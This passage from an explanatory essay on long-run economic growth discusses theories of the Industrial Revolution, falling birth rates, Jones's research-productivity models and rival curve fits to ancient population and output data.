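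The result can look like a sudden change of regime even though slow population growth caused it. Roodman calls this theory perhaps the most comprehensive of its kind, because its links between fertility, education, technology and land can account for the Malthusian era, the Industrial Revolution and the later fall in birth rates. Having so many links also makes the theory harder to test, since each needs its own evidence.

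Aghion and Howitt, the other winners of the 2025 prize, explain why companies keep innovating once growth has begun. A company with the best product earns monopoly profits, usually with the help of a patent, until a rival invents something better. The prospect of taking over these profits pays for research. If $n$ researchers together make an average of $\lambda n$ innovations a year, and each innovation multiplies productivity by $s$, the average growth rate is

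$$g = \lambda n \ln s$$

With one innovation every five years and a 10 percent gain from each, productivity grows by about 1.9 percent a year. More research produces faster growth, but it also shortens how long each winner can expect to stay ahead. This reduces the reward for research, so companies limit how much they do.

This model assumes that every innovation raises productivity by the same percentage, so growth is steady as long as the number of researchers stays the same. Steady growth depends on this assumption, which corresponds to $\varphi = 1$ in the equation for ideas that Kremer took from Jones and means that progress does not get harder as knowledge accumulates. The model shows how competition can keep growth going, but it does not explain why Britain began to industrialise when it did.

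### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All of these mechanisms could have contributed, but each would leave somewhat different evidence if it was the main cause.

| Main cause | What we would expect to find | Evidence from England |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Faster progress in trades that scientists had learned to explain | Steam engines and steel fit, but productivity began to rise about a century before the first widely used steam engine in 1712 |
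| Coal | Land loses importance as coal use spreads, especially near coalfields | Land lost importance after 1760, though imports may have contributed |
| Education | Schooling increases as technology speeds up, and better-schooled places adopt machines sooner | Literacy rose in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but other things changed too |
| A switch to landless production | Growth comes mostly from workers changing sectors, with no faster progress within each one | Output per worker began to rise within all three main sectors around 1600 |

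Evidence from individual sectors shows that farming also improved, which is a problem for the simplest version of Hansen and Prescott's theory. Their mechanism could still have operated after 1760, when land quickly became less important. Scientific understanding probably came too late to start productivity growth, but it could explain why growth continued and spread to new industries.

British national totals cannot show which cause was decisive, because coal use, science, education and factory production all increased within the same two centuries. Comparisons between smaller areas would be more informative. A coalfield with few educated workers should have industrialised before a well-educated town without cheap fuel if coal was decisive, and after it if education was. Researchers would still have to allow for the fact that coal towns could attract skilled workers and other towns could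 buy coal.

### A one-off change or part of an older acceleration?

Those who see the Industrial Revolution as a one-off change of regime can point to the English record, in which productivity shows no clear growth for 350 years, then grows slowly, and finally grows faster when land becomes less important. An economy can also escape a limit on land only once. After land's share of production has fallen close to zero, it can't fall much further, so the boost to growth must end.

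But the statistical evidence for distinct regimes is weaker than it looks. Bouscasse and colleagues built their model with one change in the growth rate between 1550 and 1800 and another in 1810, so its results would show steps even if the true growth rate rose smoothly. In the simplest version of the model, growth rises gently within the seventeenth century, from 3.2 to 4.2 percent per decade. Their estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also compatible with very slow growth. World population estimates for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent per decade, which is well within the estimate's margin of error.

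Roodman argues that growth began accelerating long before the Industrial Revolution. On his graph of world output since 10,000 BCE, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small ripples around a long upward trend. He also argues that economic theory explains accelerating growth, through feedbacks like Kremer's, more easily than constant growth. Standard models produce constant growth only when economists assume that some input grows at a fixed rate.

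The population feedback alone seems too weak to explain the acceleration in England. World population rose from about 420 million in 1500 to 1 billion in 1800. If productivity growth had risen in proportion, as in Kremer's simplest model, it would have gone from 0.4 to about 1 percent per decade. Even the lowest estimate for England after 1810 is 5 percent per decade. But this comparison exaggerates the gap, because it compares the leading economy of the time with a world average, and most of the world had not yet industrialised.

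Galor and Weil's model shows that the two readings can both be right. A slow population feedback could have brought Britain to a threshold, and education or coal could then have raised growth much faster than population did. The Industrial Revolution would then be a continuation of the older process, but not evidence that growth rates keep rising smoothly. Whether they rose again would depend on whether there was another threshold to cross, and the British record doesn't show whether there is one.

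## Falling birth rates and the steady growth that followed

By 1860, English wages were rising even though the population was growing fast. Over the next few decades, English couples began to have fewer children even though they were richer than their parents, and people in other industrial countries soon did the same. This reversed the Malthusian link between income and births. The fall in births was the later part of the demographic transition, which the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes as a historic shift towards longer lives and smaller families.

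### From high death rates to low birth rates

The transition usually starts with a fall in deaths. Before industrialisation, as many as half of all children died before the age of five, according to Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026), a Polish article about recent fertility research. Better food, cleaner water and vaccination then let more children survive. Parents kept having large families for a generation or more, so the population grew quickly until birth rates fell too. The rates in this table are invented to show the sequence.

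| Stage | Births per 1,000 people | Deaths per 1,000 people | Population growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transition | 40 | 39 | 0.1 percent |
| Deaths have fallen | 40 | 19 | 2.1 percent |
| Births are falling | 25 | 10 | 1.5 percent |
| After the transition | 11 | 11 | 0 |

World population growth peaked at about 2.1 percent a year in 1968. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts the rate at 0.83 percent for 2026 and 0.5 percent by 2046. Population would double in 33 years at the 1968 rate and in 84 years at the 2026 rate.

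Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to the research institute IISD's summary of UN figures. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, because some children die before they can become parents. In more than half of all countries, the average is below 2.1.

Population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* explains that large generations born earlier are now reaching childbearing age and people are living longer. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) therefore projects that population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN now gives an 80 percent chance of a peak this century, up from 30 percent a decade ago, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*.

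The peak could come much sooner. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, as Chip.pl reports. They compared the UN's projections with registered births in 37 countries that have nearly complete records, and think the UN's main projection is too high. They also think humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. The UN has lowered its projection for 2100 by 700 million people over the last ten years (United Nations, 2024, press release), so an earlier peak would continue a pattern of downward revisions.

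### Why richer people had fewer children

The simplest explanation for falling birth rates is that fewer children died. Parents who want two children to survive need four births on average if half of all children die, but only about 2.2 if one in ten dies. This could explain why population growth slowed after its surge, once parents noticed that more of their children were surviving. But it doesn't explain why higher incomes stopped producing larger families, or why fertility in many countries has fallen below two.

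The benefits of schooling could explain the change in the effect of income. In the model of Galor and Weil described above, parents who can comfortably afford the basics devote a fixed share $s$ of their time to children. Each child takes a share $\tau$ to raise and a further share $e$ to educate, so the number of children is

$$n = \frac{s}{\tau + e}$$

Suppose a couple spends 30 percent of its time on children. If each child takes 6 percent, the couple has five children, but if education raises this to 15 percent, the couple has two. Higher wages don't change the number, because the parents can afford more but also give up more income for every hour they spend with their children.

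Very poor parents in this model, by contrast, have to work most of the time just to feed themselves, so a higher wage frees time for childcare and they have more children. The model can therefore produce the Malthusian response at low incomes and smaller families later, when faster technological change makes education more valuable.

Where mothers do most of the childcare, a rise in men's wages lets a family afford more children. A rise in women's wages does too, but it also makes each child more expensive, because a mother gives up more pay for each hour she spends on childcare. Jones (2022) notes in *The End of Economic Growth?* that almost all economic models of fertility assume that children take a lot of time. He also cites the economists James Feyrer, Bruce Sacerdote and Ariel Stern, who suggested that births might recover as the status of women improves.

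Modern contraception came too late to have started the decline. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, about 80 years after birth rates began to fall in much of western Europe. It probably helped later generations have the number of children they wanted, but it doesn't explain why they wanted fewer.

Changes in norms are harder to test. The Freedom Frequency's introduction to an interview with Fernández-Villaverde lists weaker religious belief, smartphones, housing costs and changing gender roles as popular but unconfirmed explanations for the recent fall. Newsbomb's *Η ανθρωπότητα ίσως πλέον δεν κάνει αρκετά παιδιά*, a Greek account of his paper with Norrick, gives some of the evidence against two of these. Higher house prices reduce births among renters but raise them among owners. Italian women had only about 1.2 children each in 1995, more than a decade before the first iPhone.

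Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, instead blames modern life as a whole, which in his view makes it easy to have no children and hard to have a third. Small changes in family size can lower the average considerably. In an example from his paper with Norrick, 15 women out of 100 have no children, 10 have one, 60 have two, 10 have three and 5 have four, an average of 1.8. If 11 more women remain childless, 13 more stop at one child and nobody has four, the average drops to about 1.3, although three-quarters of the women have as many children as before.

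"Modern life" is such a broad explanation that it would be hard to refute, and Fernández-Villaverde calls it speculative. The theory based on the cost of time and education is more specific, and it fits the reversal of the old link between income and births. It fits the latest declines less well, because they are fastest in middle-income countries. Women in Thailand now have fewer than one child each on average, and those in Colombia about one, even though both countries are much poorer than the United States. The causes of low fertility today may therefore differ from those that lowered birth rates in the nineteenth century.

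### How this broke the population feedback

Smaller families, whatever their cause, broke the link in the population feedback by which higher output led to more people. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, as Roodman notes, but population grew by only about a quarter, mostly in poorer countries.

Davidson dates the break to around 1880. While labour grew along with capital and technology, doubling all three more than doubled output. Once higher output no longer led to more workers, each new machine added less than the last because there were fewer people to run it. Growth therefore continued but stopped accelerating.

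Low birth rates limit growth through people's choices, unlike a shortage of land or energy. People in rich countries could afford to raise far more children than they do, whereas farmers could not create more land. Rising output stopped increasing the supply of labour just when societies were most able to support a larger population. The limit could disappear if people chose to have more children. It could also become tighter than a limit set by land, since a fixed area of land can support a constant population indefinitely, but a population with too few births shrinks.

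Even if every couple had wanted as large a family as possible, population could hardly have grown much faster than 3 or 4 percent a year, so the feedback would eventually have stopped speeding up anyway.

### A century and a half at 2 percent

Jones reports that output per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year, which is fast enough to raise it almost twentyfold in 150 years. According to Davidson, the only real interruption was the Great Depression of the 1930s, and growth has been less regular in England and western Europe.

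This regularity is surprising. During those 150 years, Americans moved from farms to cities, fought two world wars, adopted electricity and computers, and vastly increased their spending on research. Any of these could have permanently changed the growth rate. Growth theorists need to explain why it stayed almost the same.

Jones's answer starts from the equation for ideas that Kremer also used. If $S$ is the number of researchers, the growth rate of technology is

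$$g_A = \frac{qS^{\psi}}{A^{1-\varphi}}$$

When $\varphi$ is below 1, so that ideas get harder to find, the growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. This happens when

$$g_A = R\,g_S, \qquad R = \frac{\psi}{1-\varphi}$$

where $g_S$ is the growth rate of the number of researchers. In the long run, technology and income per person therefore grow at the growth rate of research multiplied by a returns term, $R$. If researchers are a constant share of the population, $g_S$ is simply the rate of population growth.

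Jones uses a value of about 1/3 for $R$, based on the research described in the next part. With $\psi = 1$, this means that whenever technology doubles, eight times as many researchers are needed to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. For technology to keep growing by 2 percent a year, the number of researchers would have to grow by 6 percent a year.

American research effort has grown by about 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s. The formula then gives technology growth of

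$$\frac{1}{3} \times 4.3 \approx 1.4 \text{ percent a year}$$

If research grew only as fast as world population, at about 0.8 percent a year, technology growth would eventually fall to less than 0.3 percent. The fall would be slow because the large research workforce already built up would still be contributing. Starting from 1.4 percent, technology growth would be about 0.8 percent after 25 years and 0.6 percent after 50.

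The formula also helps explain why growth is steady. If technology grows unusually fast for a few years, new ideas sooner become harder to find, and growth slows again. With research growing by 4.3 percent a year, half of any small deviation disappears in about 16 years. But this keeps growth steady only while the number of researchers grows steadily, which Jones's theory doesn't require.

### More researchers for the same progress

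*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity, defined as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. Research productivity should stay constant if a given number of researchers always produces the same percentage improvement, as in Kremer's simplest model and the model of Aghion and Howitt.

Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, or around 35 percent growth a year. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In a working-paper version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated that research productivity for chips fell by an average of 6.8 percent a year.

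They found similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85 percent of the companies they studied. According to Chicago Booth, the number of researchers working on corn and soybeans grew almost 24-fold to keep yields rising.

Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of total factor productivity in the American economy as a whole with the number of researchers that research spending could pay for. They estimated this number by dividing the spending by the earnings of college-educated men. It rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by less than half. Research productivity (productivity growth per researcher) therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year.

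Bloom and colleagues' case is strong because it draws on two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. The national figures include new fields such as semiconductors and still show a steep decline in research productivity. This is evidence against the idea that progress gets harder only within each field, while researchers keep it equally easy for the whole economy by moving to new fields as old ones are exhausted. The national figures alone could be misleading if growing economies spread their research over more and more products, but the studies of individual crops, chips and diseases are evidence against that explanation.

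The national estimate is still rough because it counts spending on music, books and films as research, leaves out research in other countries, and attributes all productivity growth to new ideas. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study by Böeing and Hünermund that used the same method and found a decline outside the United States too.

The definition of research productivity also affects how we should read the results. Suppose a fixed team adds 10 bushels per acre to crop yields every decade. It achieves a 10 percent gain when yields are 100 bushels and only a 5 percent gain when they are 200, so its measured productivity halves even though its members are as inventive as before. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentage growth per researcher is the right measure for explaining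 growth rates, but a decline in it doesn't show that researchers are discovering fewer things.

Americans offset the decline by putting more people into research and keeping more of them in education for longer. Jones attributes 1.7 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth since the 1950s to such temporary changes, according to For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. The other 0.3 points is about what the formula gives for a population growing 1 percent a year.

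Steady growth in the past century seems to have depended on a rising share of workers doing research and on people spending more of their lives in school. Neither change can continue forever, because shares have an upper limit. If 1 percent of workers do research, that share can double fewer than seven times before everyone is a researcher. There is still room for growth, since many talented people in China and India, and many women everywhere, have never had the chance to become inventors.

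### What happens to ideas if population shrinks

Jones calculates what would happen if the number of people, and with it the number of researchers, fell at a constant rate $m$. Each generation would then produce fewer ideas than the one before. If income per person starts at $y_0$ and initially grows at the rate $g_0$, it approaches a ceiling $y^*$:

$$\frac{y^*}{y_0} = \left(1 + \frac{g_0}{Rm}\right)^{R/\psi}$$

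The table applies his equations to an economy in which income initially grows by 1 percent a year and population falls by 1 percent a year. Both start at 100. The last column uses $R = 1/3$ and $\psi = 1$.

| Years from the start | Population | Income per person if research productivity is constant | Income per person if ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 61 | 148 | 130 |
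| 100 | 37 | 188 | 143 |
| 200 | 14 | 237 | 153 |
| In the long run | 0 | 272 | 159 |

In the last column, income rises by 59 percent and then stops growing. With Jones's other plausible values for $R$ and $\psi$, the total gain is about 90 percent. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. Total output falls because population shrinks faster than income rises, and after 100 years output is a little more than half its original level.

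If the population stayed constant instead of shrinking, the same number of people would keep adding ideas, and income could rise without limit, though ever more slowly if ideas got harder to find. In Jones's models, long-run income growth therefore depends heavily on whether women have slightly more or slightly fewer children than are needed to replace the population.

Waiting too long to raise births might also make the decline permanent. Parents choose how many children to have without considering the ideas those children may give everyone else, so Jones compares their choices with those of a planner who does. At first, the planner would choose a growing population. But once productivity growth falls below about 0.1 percent a year, the few remaining people could add so little to existing knowledge that even the planner would let the population shrink.

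Jones does not present this as a forecast. Groups with high fertility might become a larger share of the population, and birth rates would then recover. He gives the example of ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Automation and AI might also keep ideas coming with fewer people. But knowledge could be lost as population falls, as may have happened in Tasmania, and living standards would then decline instead of levelling off.

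### Did falling birth rates stop the acceleration?

The dates in western Europe fit Davidson's explanation fairly well. Birth rates there began to fall around 1880, and the smaller generations reached working age from about 1900, when growth in the leading economies was settling at its modern rate.

The American record fits less well. Output per person there has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, as Roodman points out, while population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If growth in output per person depended on the country's own population, it should have slowed considerably. Americans could use ideas from abroad, so the population of all inventive countries matters more. But world population growth kept rising until 1968, and Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits a curve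 in which world population stays close to its accelerating path until about 2000.

Most of this later population growth took place in countries where few people could become researchers, which could explain why it did so little for growth in the leading economies. But if growth depends on the number of researchers, the timing is harder to explain, because the supply of inventors was rising faster than ever just when growth had stopped accelerating. American research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year after the 1930s, faster than the population of any large country could grow through births.

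Falling birth rates can therefore explain the steady growth only together with falling research productivity. If each researcher had remained as productive as in Kremer's simplest model, a 23-fold increase in research would have made technology grow 23 times as fast, even without further population growth.

We also can't be sure how much faster growth would have become if richer people had gone on having larger families. Bloom and colleagues' results correspond to $\varphi = -2$ when $\psi = 1$. If ideas get harder to find that quickly, the Malthusian feedback makes growth accelerate only when land's share of income is below a third. The comparable figure for England, described above, fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860. So the feedback might have become strong enough to speed up growth only shortly before birth rates fell. But research may have been easier in earlier centuries,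 in which case the feedback was stronger then.

Even a permanent baby boom would not have produced explosive growth. If population grew by 3 percent a year and $R$ were 1/3, income per person would grow by 1 percent and total output by about 4 percent. Kremer's more optimistic estimates of the exponents imply that $R$ is 2, in which case total output would grow by about 9 percent. Falling birth rates may explain why growth stayed near 3 percent instead of rising somewhat higher, but they can't explain why it never reached 30 percent, because people reproduce too slowly to produce growth that fast.

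Other changes could also have stopped the acceleration. Industry could escape its dependence on land only once, and countries could eliminate only so many years of economic decline. The weak links that Jones describes may have offset faster progress elsewhere in the economy. Roodman adds that the steady growth may be temporary, either a century-long interruption of accelerating growth or the beginning of a slowdown. Population growth has fallen, and the shares of people in research and higher education cannot rise forever, so Jones's formula predicts a slowdown unless something else substitutes for additional researchers.

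## What the long-run data can and cannot show

The steady growth of the past century may be a pause in a much longer acceleration, or the acceleration may be over. Researchers try to decide which by fitting curves to estimates of world population and output that go back 10,000 years or more. Nobody measured either for most of that time, so the early figures are largely guesses and simplifying assumptions. The curves also imply very different futures, from infinite output around 2047 to a falling population after 2030.

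### Where the numbers come from

Many of these studies take their population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer used it for 10,000 BCE to 1900, and Roodman uses it too. Such estimates draw on ancient censuses or on the number of people that a given kind of farming could feed. Published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because later estimates copy or adjust earlier ones. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

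In a 2023 article, *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues that many of the atlas's figures are little more than guesses, and that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. A researcher who uses those figures to measure economic success may just recover that view. This criticism also applies to Ashraf and Galor's comparison of countries before 1500, which uses population densities from the atlas.

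Population figures for the time before farming are worse. Kremer and Roodman use three estimates that Edward Deevey published in 1960, starting with 125,000 people a million years ago. Hanson calls these "forty year old speculations" and replaces them with two newer figures. One, based on genetic evidence, is about 10,000 people two million years ago, but it covers only the breeding population from which living people descend. The other is Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman noticed that Weiss's assumptions, 0.28 people per square kilometre on 34.5 million square kilometres, give 9.65 million people. When Roodman asked him about this, Weiss assumed that his paper contained an error.

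The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE) gives its population estimates error ranges of 1 percent for the year 2000, 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. It doesn't give the probability that the true figures lie within these ranges. Its compilers fill the gaps between scattered estimates by interpolation. Roodman avoids HYDE's population figures because a curve fitted to them would partly describe the interpolation.

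Errors of this size can create or remove an apparent acceleration. In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculates that if population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth over the 10,000 years before that. This is far more than the usual estimates, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for the year 1 is badly wrong and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives roughly a hundredfold increase over the earlier period. That is much closer to the estimates, so there may have been little or no acceleration.

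### How an assumed income becomes an estimate of output

Estimates of average income are even scarcer than those of population, and Maddison's go back only to the year 1. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes that everyone lived on $400 a year. His figure for world output in 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, is therefore just 4 million people times $400.

If income per person is constant, output grows at the same rate as population. The early output series is then the population series multiplied by a constant, so a curve that fits both has no more evidence behind it than a curve that fits one.

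Assuming constant income per person can also hide a real change. In Kremer's data, population rises from 4 million to 7 million between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, so with constant income, output rises by 75 percent. But if foragers lived on the equivalent of 500 dollars per person and early farmers on 400, output rises by only 40 percent, from 2 billion to 2.8 billion dollars. Such a fall in income is possible given Bowles's evidence that farming produced less food per hour of work.

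Roodman fills the gaps between Maddison's dates by assuming that income rose and fell with population. He points out that this assumption fails after the Black Death. His series has world income per person falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although incomes in Europe probably rose.

For his 1998 series, which Hanson adapted, Bradford De Long instead estimated early incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about 1,165 dollars more income per person, and De Long applied this relation to earlier periods. Any acceleration in population therefore automatically raises estimated income per person, which makes output accelerate even more.

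Maddison later published his own estimates for some of the same dates, and Roodman compares the two.

| Year | Income per person, Maddison | Income per person, De Long's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $467 | $404 |
| 1000 | $453 | $494 |
| 1500 | $566 | $512 |

They differ even on whether people became richer or poorer in the first thousand years. De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by four, to allow for better and more varied goods. He made no such adjustment for earlier centuries, although goods improved then too, so his series exaggerates the contrast between the industrial era and what came before.

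### Curves that reach infinity

The table compares five attempts to fit a curve to such data, where $P$ is world population and $Y$ is world output.

| Fit | Data | Growth rate in the equation | What the curve implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Population, 400 to 1958 | Proportional to $P^{1.01}$ | Infinite population in 2026 |
| Kremer, 1993 | Population, 1 million BCE to 1960 | Rises with $P^{1.22}$ | Infinite population if extrapolated |
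| Hanson, 2000 | Output, 2 million BCE to 2000 | Constant within each era | Steady growth until another era begins |
| Roodman, 2020 | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Rises with $Y^{0.55}$ | Infinite output, median year 2047 |
| Yakovenko, 2025 | Population, 10,000 BCE to 2023 | Rises with $P$, four times as steeply after 1693 | Population peak in 2030 |

The exponent, which Roodman calls $B$, equals $c - 1$ in the equation for hyperbolic growth given at the start. Growth is exponential when $B$ is 0, and the growth rate is proportional to size when $B$ is 1. When $B$ is 0.55, each doubling in size raises the growth rate by 46 percent.

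Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the curve

$$P = \frac{C}{(D-t)^M}$$

to 24 population estimates. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, report the values as $C$ = 179 billion, $D$ = 2026.87 and $M$ = 0.99. The decimal part of $D$ corresponds to 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The curve gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 63 billion for the start of 2024, when there were about 8.2 billion.

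Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues still think the curve describes most of the industrial era well. If population follows it, the growth rate is $M/(D-t)$, so one divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero in year $D$. They find such a line for about 290 years, followed by a reversal over the past six decades. However, they produced their 206 data points by smoothing scattered estimates with a numerical filter, which can make a line look straighter than the evidence justifies.

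Kremer instead compared the growth rate between successive dates with the population at the time. Using data up to 1960, he estimated the exponent at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. If the model is correct, the data are compatible with values within about two standard errors of this estimate (1.0 to 1.4).

Garfinkel objects that a single jump in growth would give a similar result. Suppose population was constant until 1700 and then grew by 2 percent a year. A regression on the whole period would find a clearly positive exponent, because growth was faster when population was larger, even though the growth rate changed only once. The test therefore needs data from before the Industrial Revolution. When Garfinkel used only population data up to 1700, he found an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent was clearly above zero for most of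 the period, but mainly because of a single interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

### Roodman's random shocks

Roodman adds chance to the equation. Informally, his model is

$$\text{growth rate} = sY^B + \delta + \text{random shock}$$

where $s$ measures how productively people reinvest output, and $\delta$ is negative if knowledge and equipment decay. A shock in one century affects the next, because growth depends on the size of the economy. An epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel, for example, also delays everything the wheel would have made possible. Kremer's method treats the error in each period as separate and so leaves this out.

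Roodman's preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations starting from 2019 output, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. He finds that output would almost certainly become infinite eventually.

Altering the ancient data changes the median year surprisingly little. Multiplying or dividing the oldest output figures by about 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, moves it only to 2043 or 2050. Other choices matter more. Extending the data back to a million BCE and using annual figures after 1950 gives 2060. With De Long's series, which ends in 2000, the median year is 2022, already in the past.

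The small standard errors assume that growth really follows this equation. One reason to doubt this is that the equation predicts growth from the size of the economy alone, whatever the current growth rate. Ignoring random shocks, infinite output 28 years after 2019 requires growth in 2019 of about

$$\frac{1}{0.55 \times 28} = 6.5 \text{ percent a year}$$

Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year. Starting from that rate, the same exponent gives infinite output in about 2068. The 2047 date therefore assumes that growth was already much faster than it actually was.

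The model also does poorly with other quantities. For population alone, the median year for reaching infinity is 2175. For income per person, the typical simulation reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. An equation with one variable cannot reproduce the Malthusian process in which population growth kept incomes low for thousands of years before incomes rose rapidly.

### Hanson's steady eras

Hanson adds together several exponential curves:

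$$Y = c_1e^{r_1t} + c_2e^{r_2t} + \dots$$

Each term grows at its own constant rate, and total growth is the average of these rates weighted by the size of each term. A term that grows by 2 percent a year adds 0.1 percentage points to total growth when it makes up 5 percent of output, and 1 point when it makes up half. Total growth therefore rises as a fast-growing term overtakes a slow one, and then levels off.

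Hanson's four-term curve matches his 54 data points with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbolic curve has an average error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison gives Hanson's curve an advantage, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three. One of his four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, does not correspond to any obvious kind of economy and seems to be there only to make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough.

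Hanson therefore prefers a version with three terms and an adjustable transition between them:

$$Y = \left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}$$

$x$ is the old economy and $y$ is the new one. The change from one to the other is abrupt when $a$ is large and slow when $a$ is close to zero. Hanson estimates that $a$ is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. The average error is 1.7 percent. The doubling time for industry is 6.3 years.

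This is much shorter than the 15 years in his other version, because here the transition to industry is only half complete in 2020. Growth should then be between 5 and 6 percent a year, halfway between the farming rate and about 11 percent, and still rising. The actual rate between 2000 and 2019 was 3.7 percent, which is well below that even if we add 0.7 points to adjust for better goods, as De Long does. So recent growth has been slower than both Roodman's curve and Hanson's preferred one imply.

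Hanson also fitted each version to data up to 1900 and checked how well it predicted growth by 2000. Output in his data grew by a factor of 37. The four-term curve predicts a factor of 35, and the three-term curve, which Hanson prefers, predicts only 22.

Roodman objects that the equation has no theory behind it. Taken literally, it implies that the industrial economy already existed two million years ago but was too small to notice until now.

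### Separate growth before and after 1700

Yakovenko fits only population, with an equation that allows growth to be exponential at first and hyperbolic later:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{P}{T} + \frac{P^2}{C}$$

While population is small, the first term dominates and the growth rate is close to $1/T$. As population increases, the second term becomes the larger one. For 10,000 BCE to 1700, Yakovenko finds $T$ = 2,800 years, so population initially doubles about every 1,900 years. This curve would reach infinity in 3130 and would give only 0.8 billion people today.

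The population estimates rise far above the curve after 1700, so Yakovenko refits the equation with new values. The two curves cross in 1693, when the growth rate jumps from about 0.09 to 0.39 percent a year. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The second curve reaches infinity in 2030, but actual population has been below it since about 2000. A third adjustment replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030.

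Yakovenko's fit supports Garfinkel's view that growth changed around the Industrial Revolution, but not his doubt that it was accelerating before then. Neither result is very secure. Yakovenko's figures before 1800 come from HYDE, so interpolation may explain some of the smoothness, and two separately fitted curves will show a break even if the true change was gradual. The predicted peak also looks too low. The World Bank data he uses give 8.06 billion people for 2023, and growth of more than 0.8 percent a year since then would already have brought the total above 8.23 billion.

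### Smooth acceleration, steps or S-curves

Christiano and Roodman replied to Garfinkel's review at length in the comments. All three agreed that the early data are poor, but they disagreed about what to believe without better data.

Christiano starts from the view that growth accelerates continuously but irregularly. A model with three growth rates and two dates of change can match many histories, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a simpler model. He also thinks the data after 1500, which are the most reliable, fit abrupt steps badly, because growth rose over several centuries. In his view, people take the steps seriously mainly because of traditional stories about an agricultural and an industrial revolution.

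Garfinkel replies that these stories draw on much more than estimates of world output. Farmers could clear land and accumulate draft animals, while mobile foragers could accumulate little. Industrial societies added fossil fuels and organised research. He suspects that growth in each earlier era was irregular but stayed below a rough ceiling, and that removing the ceiling took a few centuries. In that case, world totals could rise gradually even though the economy had changed fundamentally. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also raised population in Europe and Asia after 1500, which makes the underlying trend harder to see.

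Modern countries show that a barrier can hold down growth whatever the size of the population. Garfinkel gives the example of Korea, where the South may have grown about ten times as fast as the North for long periods because their institutions differed. Growth can therefore jump when a country removes such a barrier.

Christiano answers that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies makes a sudden change harder to explain. If each difference raised growth separately and at a different time, overall growth would rise smoothly. Garfinkel thinks the changes were linked, as in Allen's account of high wages and cheap coal in Britain. Such links could explain why several changes came together, but each link needs its own evidence.

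Other participants proposed S-curves, in which something grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. The economic historian Anton Howes gave the example of tractors. The first farms to replace their ploughs gain the most, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has a tractor. He sees growth in the whole economy as a series of such gains, which looks exponential when new ones arrive often and stagnates when they don't. Another commenter suggested that the Industrial Revolution is one large S-curve, and that growth will fall towards zero once people have found most of the important inventions.

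Christiano objected that productivity in fields such as semiconductors, batteries and farming has improved fairly steadily for decades or longer. This can be true even if each invention follows an S-curve, because many overlapping S-curves can add up to steady progress. The growth rate of the whole economy then depends on how often people make new advances and how large those advances are, which we can't learn from the history of a single invention.

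### Whether the exponent has to be 1

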